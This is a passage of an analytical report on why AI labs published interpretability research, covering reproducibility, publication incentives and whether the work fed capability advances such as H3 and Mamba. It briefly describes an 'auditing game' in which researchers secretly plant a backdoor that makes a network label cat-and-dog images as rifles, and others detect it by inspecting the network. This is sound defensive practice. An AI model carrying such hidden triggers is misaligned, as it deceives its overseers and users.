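TransformerLens is most convenient for models that fit on one machine. A later library, NNsight, can send an experiment to shared servers that hold much larger public models, giving outsiders the kind of access to large models that Garcon gave Anthropic's researchers. In 2025 Anthropic released its own tools for tracing circuits, and these too run on public models made by other organisations.

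### Which results an outsider could check

Outsiders could check the findings about InceptionV1 most directly. Anyone who runs the same photograph through the same weights gets the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Reading the weights is easier still, because "Zoom In" links to web pages that display them for individual neurons, including the car detector. Researchers could get the model without permission or help from Google or OpenAI, so Borowski and colleagues could test people on the same network that the 2017 article had used, and Geirhos and colleagues could alter it to make its pictures misleading.

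This access has outlasted the software. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), which came from a community college, returned to a question the Circuits thread raised four years earlier. It recommended building dashboards that show all the network's features at once, much as Microscope had done for its neurons.

Feature visualizations are harder to reproduce exactly because they start from random noise and small differences in the settings change the result. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* describes an attempt to recreate one of Microscope's images with a short program. The new picture was close to OpenAI's but not identical. A close match is usually good enough, since the claim is about what the neuron detects.

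The toy models of superposition were also easy to check. Researchers at Redwood, OpenAI and DeepMind repeated parts of the work before publication without needing Anthropic's trained networks. A new run starts from different random weights, which might rotate the pentagon of features but doesn't change its shape.

In the work on transformers, anyone could check Elhage and colleagues' equations on paper and apply them to another attention-only model, but outsiders could not check the statements about particular trained models. They couldn't confirm that 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues, or study the three heads that Olsson and colleagues chose from the model with 13 billion weights. They also couldn't examine and judge for themselves the neurons behind the 35% and 60% figures for softmax linear units.

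Withholding the weights made the software error behind the faulty diagram of connected heads harder to detect. A reader with the weights could have applied the printed formula and seen that the diagram did not match. A reader who instead trained a similar model and got a different picture could not have told whether the cause was an error or an ordinary difference between the two models.

Substitute models were in some ways better than the originals for testing the general claim that language models form induction heads, because agreement across separately trained models is stronger evidence than a second run on the same model. Tom Lieberum found such heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which other organisations had trained on different text. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* used another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads in each layer, to test explanations of how the heads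 work.

Disagreement is much harder to interpret. Yin and Steinhardt's results for their smallest models fit poorly with those of Olsson and colleagues, but the two teams used different models and different ways of removing heads. Running both methods on Anthropic's original models would help show which difference mattered, but only Anthropic can do that.

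## Why the labs thought interpretability was safe to share

OpenAI gave the clearest official reasons for sharing interpretability research, in a 2018 policy document and a 2019 announcement. Olah's reasoning is known mainly from another researcher's account. In its announcement, OpenAI treated interpretability as research that helps make AI safer, and so did Olah. These sources contain little about what the companies stood to gain, so readers have to infer it from what the companies did.

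In 2017 publishing hardly needed a reason, because it was normal practice. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that AI researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. Google was following this practice when it published "Feature Visualization", and perhaps nobody there separately decided that interpretability was safe to share.

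### Publishing less, but sharing safety research

Bostrom's main worry about openness was that it would make the race to build advanced AI closer. If the leading company had a working system but needed six more months to make it safe, a competitor with the same algorithms could overtake it in that time. With enough competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without the safeguards. A safety method that made the system slower would be hard to adopt for the same reason.

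Openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, as long as it did not reveal too much else. It would let outsiders help with safety work, where they might be especially useful. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about a system's performance but much less about its safety, so they can more easily fool themselves about how safe it is.

Interpretability only partly fits this exception. An explanation of how a network recognises cars helps an inspector look for faults, but it is also a scientific finding about neural networks, and Bostrom was wary of openness about science. He thought early openness was less harmful, though, because anything released long before advanced AI would probably have spread by then anyway. The group also worked mostly on InceptionV1, an old network that was already public, so its findings did not reveal anyone's current technology.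 This last point is an inference, and OpenAI did not mention it in its 2019 announcement.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and that many people feared secrecy would concentrate power over AI in a few hands.

OpenAI made a distinction similar to Bostrom's in its 2018 Charter. It published most of its research at the time, but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" to become more important. The Charter does not define safety research or mention interpretability.

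In March 2019, OpenAI announced activation atlases and called its work with Google "safety-relevant". It cited the need to audit networks, and pointed out that one network's reliance on noodles to recognise woks resembled the errors behind unfair or biased decisions. OpenAI did not discuss in the announcement whether the same understanding could help Google, or anyone else, build a stronger model.

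### The contrast with GPT-2

Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had used the Charter to justify withholding the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) introduced the model and quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less. OpenAI also withheld the training data and training code, but released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

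OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In May 2019 it released one with 345 million weights and shared the two largest with selected partners, who were helping society prepare for such models. In a six-month follow-up post, OpenAI said that staged release and sharing with partners were likely to be a foundation of responsible publication for powerful models that generate text or images.

Some of the same people worked on OpenAI's announcements of GPT-2 and activation atlases. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and gave feedback on the one about activation atlases. Nick Cammarata, from the interpretability team, gave feedback on the GPT-2 announcement. They probably applied the same policy to both, although OpenAI quoted the Charter only for GPT-2.

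OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, spam and abuse. It was less protective of the idea behind the model, since it published the technical paper and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI would withhold a finished tool that anyone could abuse, but poor evidence of how it would have treated an interpretability result that helped rival labs.

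### Olah's bet on understanding

In November 2019, Evan Hubinger described Olah's reasoning in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, and Olah confirmed that the description was fairly accurate. Olah accepted that interpretability probably speeds up progress in AI capabilities and that this was partly bad, but he was willing to bet that the benefits would be greater.

At that time, researchers improved neural networks largely by trial and error. Some had automated the process with neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best. Olah wanted researchers to design networks deliberately, by finding out why a network works and using that knowledge to improve it. His bet depended on whether this could compete with trial and error:

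- If it could, interpretability would make AI advance faster. But developers would also understand their systems far better, and Olah expected this to help considerably with making them safe.
- If it couldn't, interpretability would not speed up AI in this way. Safety researchers would lose the benefits of deliberate design, but they could still use interpretability to inspect finished models.

Olah therefore expected the harm to come only with a large benefit. He also expected deliberate design to change what developers worried about. By analogy, someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realise that a bigger bridge needs more care. After seeing one engineer calculate the loads, that person would notice when another engineer had not.

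Olah considered inspection the most important benefit. His team at OpenAI practised it with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for example by making it label any image containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle. Another then had to find the change by examining the inside of the network, without looking at its mistakes.

Olah later also argued that deliberate design was still so far behind trial and error that interpretability would need a lot of progress before it could speed up AI development. He expected safety to benefit first, and thought it already had. He said he would have been somewhat more cautious about this reasoning if interpretability had seemed to be accelerating AI at that point.

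One reader of Hubinger's post objected that partial understanding of neural networks might be more dangerous than none. The reader suggested that trial and error alone might never produce a general AI, while a moderate understanding might be enough to build one but not to make it safe. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced human intelligence by trial and error, so AI researchers could probably build a general AI that way too. In that case, he argued, it would be better if the fastest route to advanced AI were also one that people understood.

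Another reader worried that a good explanation of the best existing models would help other researchers narrow down the designs worth trying. They could then find stronger models sooner, still by trial and error, and nobody would yet understand the new ones.

This second objection is harder to answer because it describes an outcome between Olah's two. A company could take one useful trick from an interpretability paper without changing how it designs models, and AI would advance faster with little gain in safety. Olah's point about timing answers the objection only if such tricks are rare. Safety researchers were still arguing about this in 2023, in posts such as *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*

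### Anthropic's version of the rule

Anthropic set out its own policy in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), after all the main papers of the period had appeared. The document divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research aims to make AI better at tasks in general, and Anthropic usually does not publish it, to avoid speeding up progress. Work on "alignment capabilities" develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether models really have those qualities, and Anthropic puts mechanistic interpretability in this group.

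These categories depend on a project's purpose. But a study meant to improve safety can also help someone build a stronger model, so calling it alignment science does not settle whether publishing it is wise.

In an online comment, probably from early 2023 or before, Olah wrote that "we", presumably Anthropic, did not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". For each release, including interpretability work, they weighed the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating AI, and difficult cases went through a formal review.

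### A game about cooperation

Four months after the activation atlas paper, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield of OpenAI examined when competing AI companies would keep investing in safety, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their model, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of safety work, which can mean testing a system for longer or delaying its release, and defects if it cuts that work to move faster. Companies that cooperate still compete on everything else.

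The model was not about publishing, so using it to analyse publication is an adaptation. Here "cooperate" becomes "publish", and a lab's payoff depends on its own choice and its rival's:

| | Rival publishes | Rival keeps its work secret |
|---|---|---|
| Lab publishes | a | b |
| Lab keeps its work secret | c | d |

If the lab thinks its rival will publish with probability p, publishing is the better choice when

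p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

The left side is the average payoff from publishing, and the right side is the average payoff from secrecy.

The first example is an interpretability paper, with invented numbers. A lab that publishes one gains 3 points from recruits, reputation and outside corrections, but loses 1 point because the paper helps its rival a little. The lab gains 4 points from reading a paper by the rival.

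| Interpretability paper | Rival publishes | Rival keeps its work secret |
|---|---|---|
| Lab publishes | 3 − 1 + 4 = 6 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Lab keeps its work secret | 4 | 0 |

Publishing is 2 points better in both columns. The lab should publish even if it is certain the rival will not, so it doesn't need to trust the rival.

Now suppose the paper describes a way to train much stronger models, and publishing it costs the lab 5 points instead of 1.

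| Training method | Rival publishes | Rival keeps its work secret |
|---|---|---|
| Lab publishes | 3 − 5 + 4 = 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Lab keeps its work secret | 4 | 0 |

Secrecy is now 2 points better in both columns. If the rival faces the same payoffs, both labs keep their methods secret and get 0, although each would get 2 if both published. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They feared the same result for safety, with every company cutting its precautions even though all would prefer a more careful industry.

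Trust becomes important when the labs gain something extra by both publishing. Suppose the two training methods work better in combination, which adds 4 points for each lab if both are public. The payoff for publishing together rises from 2 to 6, and the lab should publish if

6p − 2(1 − p) > 4p

This is true when p is greater than one half. A lab should therefore publish if it thinks its rival probably will, and not otherwise.

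Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each changes one term in the rule. The examples in the table come from their work and from OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

| Factor | Effect on the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises p | Companies disclose how much they invest in safety |
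| Shared upside | Raises a | Specialists in fraud and risk from different companies meet to compare methods |
| Low exposure | Raises b | Electronics makers had to use lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so they lost little if a competitor refused |
| Low advantage | Lowers c | A company that ignores the USB standard makes a plug that fits almost nothing |
| Shared downside | Lowers d | After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants |

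(A footnote in the paper swaps the effects of b and c, but the main text has them the right way round.)

The labs probably shared interpretability research mainly because they risked little by doing so. A lab that published a study of InceptionV1 lost very little if its rivals published nothing in return.

Askell and colleagues also listed subjects that companies might research together, including the formal verification of AI systems, shared benchmarks and datasets, projects in health and sustainability, and defences against faked media. They allowed for other broadly useful safety work but did not name interpretability, although OpenAI had just finished an interpretability project with Google. They cited a 2018 paper by Olah and colleagues as evidence that people still could not fully explain a network's decisions. This makes safety hard for customers and regulators to judge, so they can't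 easily reward careful companies or penalise careless ones.

Better interpretability could therefore make cooperation on safety easier, if the explanations it provides are accurate. In its summary, OpenAI describes a hypothetical company that rushes drones to market with a popular "interpretability" feature. The feature's explanations are reassuring but misleading, and regulators lack the expertise to notice the problem until there is a disaster.

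Later researchers have been careful about which safety topics are suitable for rivals to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warned that some safety methods also improve a model's performance, and that joint work between rivals such as the United States and China can leak sensitive information. It found protocols and ways to verify facts about AI systems particularly suitable for cooperation.

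### How much cheap sharing reveals

In the first example, a completely selfish lab would publish its interpretability paper. So when a real lab publishes one, its rivals learn very little about whether it would also cooperate when doing so would hurt its own interests.

Suppose half of all labs would share results even when sharing hurts them, and the other half only when it helps them. Both kinds publish the interpretability paper, so a rival that sees it should still put the chance that the lab is the generous kind at 50%. The rival learns more when a lab publishes the training method, because sharing that hurts the lab. If every generous lab publishes the method, and one in five of the others does so by misjudgment, the chance rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%.

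Askell and colleagues noted that companies should be willing to give something up to show credibly that they intend to cooperate. OpenAI promised something of this kind in its Charter. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This would typically happen when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would give up far more by keeping that promise than by publishing an atlas of an image classifier.

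Sharing that requires little sacrifice can still be a useful start. Askell and colleagues recommended that companies open up gradually, so that neither side has much to gain by cheating at any one step. People who have worked together on something harmless may find it easier to cooperate later on something more important. The activation atlas paper is a poor test of this, since most of its authors had been colleagues at Google and already trusted one another.

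### Recruits, reputation and outside help

The companies also had selfish reasons to publish. Bostrom pointed out that AI researchers like to work where they can publish, because their papers show other employers what they can do. The most talented young researchers have the most to gain from this, so a company that wants to hire them has a reason to be open. Publishing also brings prestige and lets managers compare their teams with outside work.

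OpenAI ended its announcement of activation atlases by inviting readers to apply for jobs. This is weak evidence of its motives for publishing, because it also advertised jobs at the end of its GPT-2 announcement, where it explained why it was withholding a model.

Interpretability had a particular need for new people because so few researchers worked on it. According to Hubinger, Olah hoped to attract neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complicated circuits. He also thought the field would appeal to machine-learning researchers who couldn't afford to train large models. Newcomers needed published methods and examples to start from, and a company that supplied these could later hire the people who had taught themselves. In 2025 Amodei made a similar appeal to neuroscientists and academics, and mentioned that Anthropic's interpretability team had openings.

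Outsiders also did useful work for nothing, such as advising the Circuits team and checking parts of Anthropic's paper on superposition.

A company can profit from an idea that it gives away if it owns something that makes the idea more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Even if others copy the method, the company benefits because it owns such deposits. Similarly, Anthropic published its findings about transformers but kept its large language models and Garcon, the software for examining them, so it could apply the findings in ways that most readers could not. Anthropic may not have planned this advantage, since Garcon would have been hard to release. It also kept its tiny models, which could hardly have helped a competitor, so it may have withheld some things to save effort.

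By 2025 the commercial motive was explicit. In his essay warning competitors that Anthropic would seek a "unique advantage" from interpretability, Amodei expected that advantage mainly in industries that value explanations. Mortgage lenders, for example, must by law be able to explain their decisions, which rules out some AI models.

If interpretability becomes a selling point, a lab loses more by publishing its research. In the first example, if that loss rose from 1 point to 4, the lab would be 1 point better off keeping its work secret, whatever its rival did. But Amodei also wanted competitors to invest more, and published methods make it easier for them to catch up. Anthropic could still hope to apply those methods better than anyone else.

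This report can't establish why Google or OpenAI published years earlier, when nobody was selling a product based on this research. The researchers probably meant what they said about safety and understanding. Long before Anthropic existed, Olah was spending his own time on explanatory articles and his own money on Distill's prize. That work also built his reputation, but there were quicker ways to advance a career in machine learning. The employers' motives are harder to judge, because concern for safety and self-interest were both reasons to publish.

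### The policies in 2026

OpenAI's Charter, including its sentence about sharing safety research, was still on the company's website in June 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which the company's chief executive had published two months earlier, listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It made no commitment to publish safety research and omitted the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project. Instead, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

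Altman also called the original worry about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced", though he credited it with leading OpenAI to release models step by step. OpenAI therefore now seems to regard its best-known decision to withhold research as a mistake.

Anthropic's 2023 statement was still online in July 2026, so its published position was still that it generally withholds capabilities research and counts mechanistic interpretability as safety work. OpenAI's position is less clear. Altman promised that the company would be open about when and why its principles changed, but he did not mention the Charter or explain whether the new list of principles replaces it.

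## Whether published interpretability helped make models more capable

OpenAI and Anthropic shared interpretability research on the assumption that it would improve safety more than performance. One way to test this is to look for cases in which someone used an interpretability result to build a better model, and there are only a handful of clear ones. How much each case counts against the assumption depends on how well the new design worked, whether developers of leading models adopted it, and whether researchers would have found it anyway.

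### Checkerboards in generated images

In a 2019 comment under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah named the best candidate so far, *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016), a Distill article he had helped write at Google. It explained why images made by neural networks often had a faint checkerboard pattern, especially in bright colours.

Image-generating networks often start with a small, rough picture and enlarge it. In deconvolution, then the usual method, each point in the small picture paints a square in the larger one. Suppose the squares are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart. Along a row, every second pixel gets paint from two squares and the pixels between them from only one. The same happens down the columns, so some pixels get paint from four squares and others from one. Networks could in theory learn weights that even this out,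 but they rarely did so completely.

The fix was to enlarge the picture by copying the nearest pixels, then apply an ordinary convolution. This removed the checkerboards in two different kinds of image generator. With deconvolution, they were visible even before training, which is good evidence that deconvolution itself caused them.

Odena and colleagues showed the improvement in pictures, not benchmark scores. Olah was struck that the success was mostly in getting models to do what people intend. The work by Odena and colleagues was also interpretability only in a loose sense, because they analysed an operation that engineers had chosen rather than features that a network had learned. It is unclear how many leading image generators used the remedy.

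### Why state space models are cheaper

The best-documented case of interpretability research helping to make models more capable came in December 2022, nine months after Anthropic's paper on induction heads. Researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo were trying to improve state space models, an alternative to attention that needs less computation to handle long texts.

An attention head compares each token with itself and every earlier token. A passage of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and a passage of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million, so ten times the text costs a hundred times as much. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it once per token:

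xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at position i, xᵢ is the state, yᵢ is the output, and A, B, C and D are weights. Text that is ten times as long takes only ten times as many updates, and the model needs only the latest state to write the next token. In training, a program can calculate all the steps together, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to N log N for N tokens, compared with N² for attention.

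The drawback is that the model must compress all its input so far into the state. If the state is a single number, with A = 0.5 and B = 1, an input of 1 leaves a trace of 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. Every input fades at this rate, however important it is. State space models did well on audio but were clearly worse than transformers at language.

### Associative recall and H3

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two artificial tasks to look for the missing ability. In the induction head task, a special marker appears twice in a sequence, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads several pairs and must complete one of them. For example, after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" the answer is 2. Fu and colleagues justified these tasks by citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that such abilities account for most in-context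 learning.

They concluded that existing state space models had trouble remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across the sequence. Their new layer, H3, adds both abilities:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, much like the queries, keys and values in attention, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. SSM_shift and SSM_diag are state space models. SSM_shift stores the last few tokens, while SSM_diag can keep information for the rest of the text. The table tracks the part of the layer that handles the key "a".

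| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the previous token "a"? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value in storage | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Is the current token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The output is the third row multiplied by the second. SSM_shift works much like the previous-token head that an induction head relies on. But Fu and colleagues also credited linear attention, an older approximation of attention that needs less computation and did not come from Anthropic.

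They tested two-layer models on the artificial tasks and 12-layer models, with about 125 million weights, on ordinary web text. They measured the 12-layer models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
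|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, so the artificial tasks had tested something important. But results on those tasks only roughly predicted results on real text. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but slightly better on real text.

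Fu and colleagues highlighted the hybrid of H3 with two attention layers, which beat the transformer. The hybrid built on Gated State Spaces beat the transformer by nearly as much, although Gated State Spaces alone had failed the recall tasks. Most of the H3 hybrid's advantage therefore seems to have come from mixing two kinds of layer rather than from the part that interpretability inspired.

The team then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion weights. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text (lower is better), compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. It averaged 56.8% on a set of language tasks when given no examples in the prompt, compared with 54.6% for GPT-Neo. With long prompts, a hybrid with 1.3 billion weights generated text 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. These were good results for a university group, but GPT-3,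 released two years earlier, was more than 60 times as large as the biggest hybrid.

### Hyena, and a test that was too easy

Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy*. A Hyena layer alternates between long convolutions, which mix information from across the text, and multiplication by versions of the input. H3 is a Hyena layer with two such steps. Recall and induction tasks helped the researchers choose their design. They described these tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability and cited both of Anthropic's transformer papers. They also made the tasks harder, for example by enlarging the vocabulary.

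Poli and colleagues reported that a Hyena model with 335 million weights matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less computation. The Hyena operation was twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

By December 2023, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, including Poli, had found that the match was not as close as it seemed. For *Zoology* (2023), they trained 17 language models and compared the new designs with a strong, up-to-date transformer. The new designs were worse by up to 2.1 points of perplexity, and on average 82% of the gap came from associative recall. In a typical failure, a model could not complete the phrase "Hakuna Matata" even though it had appeared earlier in the text. Tokens like this made up only 6.4% of the text, but a transformer with 70 million weights predicted them better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

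The earlier recall tasks had not revealed this because each sequence contained only one question, always at the same place, and the tasks used fewer than 50 different tokens. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances. Arora and colleagues built a harder version, multi-query associative recall, and found that the new layers did poorly on it because they applied the same filters to every text. Adding a little attention, only at positions where a phrase was repeated, closed 97.4% of the gap.

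These results support the idea that recall is central to language modelling, since it was the main ability lacking in the models that needed less compute. But doing well on the tasks that Fu and colleagues used was not enough, and the most effective fix was to add back some attention.

### Mamba and later designs

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes a state space model in which each token influences how much of the old state the model keeps and how much new information it adds. This lets the model ignore filler and retain a name, whereas an ordinary state space model uses the same A, B and C for every token. Gu and Dao based this on intuition from the induction head task and a related copying task, and they reused part of H3's design.

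Mamba solved the induction head task on sequences of more than a million tokens. A Mamba model with about 3 billion weights performed as well as transformers twice its size, and generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size. These results were more impressive than H3's, but Mamba was still weak at recall. *Linear Transformers with Learnable Kernel Functions are Better In-Context Models* (2024) reports that Mamba failed multi-query recall at every size tested.

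Researchers still use these tasks. *Geometric SSM* (2025) extends the induction head task so that a sequence of tokens, instead of a single marker, triggers the recall. In *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026), a model has to store up to 1,024 pairs, chosen from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, before answering any questions. One version answered 99.9% correctly with 256 pairs and 57.2% with 1,024. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) shows that researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026.

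Companies have also adopted alternatives to attention that need less computation. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, introduced Kimi Linear in 2025, and Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, studied how to make its main component more powerful. But Kimi Linear belongs to the linear attention family, which is older than H3 and helped to inspire it. Kimi Linear's existence therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic's papers made a difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't rule out that those models use something descended from H3 or Mamba.

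### Fixes that came from studying attention

Potts (2025) gives a longer list of improvements in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts credits induction heads with leading to better state space models, including H3, and points to several discoveries about attention.

An attention sink is a token (often the first in the text) that receives a large share of a head's attention although it has little to do with the prediction. Because a head's shares add up to 1, the attention must go somewhere even when no token is useful. Engineers who know this can keep the sink in memory when they discard other old tokens, which helps a model stay stable over a long text. Vision transformers have a similar problem, and researchers improved them by adding spare tokens, called registers, for the model to use as scratch space.

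Potts also mentions positional encodings, the signals that give a transformer the order of its tokens. Researchers learned why the original scheme worked poorly on long texts and designed better ones, which helped current models handle very long inputs. This is the clearest example on the list of a change used in leading models.

It is less clear whether the analysis behind the attention fixes is an example of interpretability. Potts says much of it was informal and relied on intuition and experiments, but still counts it as interpretability. By that definition, almost any engineer who investigates why a model fails is doing interpretability. Potts does not trace the fixes to the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic papers of 2017 to 2022, so the fixes are weak evidence about the effects of publishing those papers.

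### Inspiration and cause

The Hyena researchers wrote in their acknowledgements that their work would not have been possible without research on the mechanisms of transformers, including the induction heads paper. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, quotes this as evidence of spillover. The acknowledgement is good evidence that the researchers read Anthropic's work and found it useful, but it can't show that they would have failed without it, and authors are often generous in acknowledgements.

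Measuring the effect of publication requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Suppose an interpretability paper led to a design that cuts the cost of training by 20%, and another group would have found the same design a year later without the paper. Then the paper is responsible for only one year of the savings.

The delay would probably have been short. Associative recall was an old idea, which Arora and colleagues trace to 1969. Fu and colleagues took their version of the task from a 2016 paper on neural networks with fast-changing weights, not from Anthropic. The main obstacle for Mamba was speed. Gu and Dao describe selection as quite natural and note that others had tried special cases of it. But selection ruled out the fast convolution method, so they had to write a new algorithm suited to the hardware.

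However, Arora and colleagues also write that researchers adopted associative recall as a design tool because Anthropic's papers had linked it to in-context learning. The induction heads paper seems to have led researchers to design models that do well on a task they already knew about. This probably saved some time, but nobody has estimated how much.

### When publication favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a result will help people who might misuse it more than people trying to prevent the harm. They mainly discuss deliberate misuse, but they suggest that the same question applies to careless users. In interpretability, the "attackers" would be developers who use a result to build stronger models without making them safer, and the "defenders" safety researchers.

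Publishing a result helps defenders more than attackers if defenders could not have found it themselves, can use it, and have a remedy that works and is easy to distribute. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a company can write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming the same of their own field. They tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases where AI research could be misused.

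The people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. The Stanford group may have been in that zone. Its members could design and train a new kind of layer, but had not been reverse-engineering small transformers.

Who benefits from a publication also depends on its form. Trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model, code helps less skilled users, and a strong scientific insight helps experts who could nearly have reached it themselves. Anthropic published its insights about transformers but kept most of its models and tools private, which by this reasoning were the parts that the strongest engineers needed least.

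Publishing the induction heads paper looks doubtful if judged only on security. The paper gave designers of new models a quick test but gave safety researchers no remedy they could use immediately. But Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left the wider benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, out of their analysis, and the main argument for publishing interpretability research was that it would help the field grow.

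They also rejected the argument that someone else would soon publish the same thing. In their view, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, even if H3 would have appeared without Anthropic, that would not by itself justify Anthropic's decision to publish.

### The dispute of 2023

H3 alarmed some AI safety researchers, and their discussion on Twitter led Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They knew of two capability papers whose authors confirmed that the induction heads work had been a core motivation. They thought interpretability had otherwise led to very few capability gains, but did not find this very reassuring, because the methods might have been too weak to help with either safety or performance yet. They also expected a few results to matter far more than the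 rest, so several harmless publications would be poor evidence that the next one was safe.

Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommended deciding case by case. They thought that a paper describing one more circuit carried very little risk and could be published widely, but that an insight into how networks work in general should go first to a small number of trusted people. This resembles Anthropic's procedure, which Olah had described by mid-March 2023 in reply to a reader worried about Hyena. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considered safe to publish.

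Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, wanted more secrecy. Ideally, a large community of interpretability researchers would share results freely but only with each other, and promise not to use them to build stronger models. Soares did not think the field was close to dangerous insights yet, and accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected researchers to find major capability improvements before they understood AI well enough to make it safe, and wanted them to stop publishing openly before that happened. He also thought it much more urgent to stop publishing research that aimed directly at stronger models.

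Others doubted that anyone could tell in advance which results would help safety and which would help capability. A contributor who signed as Lucius argued that safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Anyone who could do that could probably also design much better models. On this view, any insight deep enough to matter would help both safety and capability. Stephen Casper, another contributor, partly disagreed, because most existing ways of making models more interpretable also made them perform worse.

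Neel Nanda replied that "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard. Nanda thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone build a stronger model without improving understanding, but that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse them. Choosing good projects mattered more, in Nanda's view. Commenting later on the H3 case study, Nanda argued that the benefits of a thriving academic field outweighed some capability spillover, and that barriers to sharing would be toxic to the field. Nanda also saw a gain in persuading researchers to switch from building stronger models to interpretability, even if some of their new work could also help make models more capable.

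The strength of this reply depends on how large the spillovers are. Chan commented on the H3 case study that, as far as he knew, no capability advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Another commenter answered that interpretability had done just as little for safety, and had inspired more attempts to improve performance than to make models safer. There were a few attempts to make models safer, such as adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. But if interpretability has had little effect on either capabilities or safety, the lack of capability gains is a weak argument for publishing.

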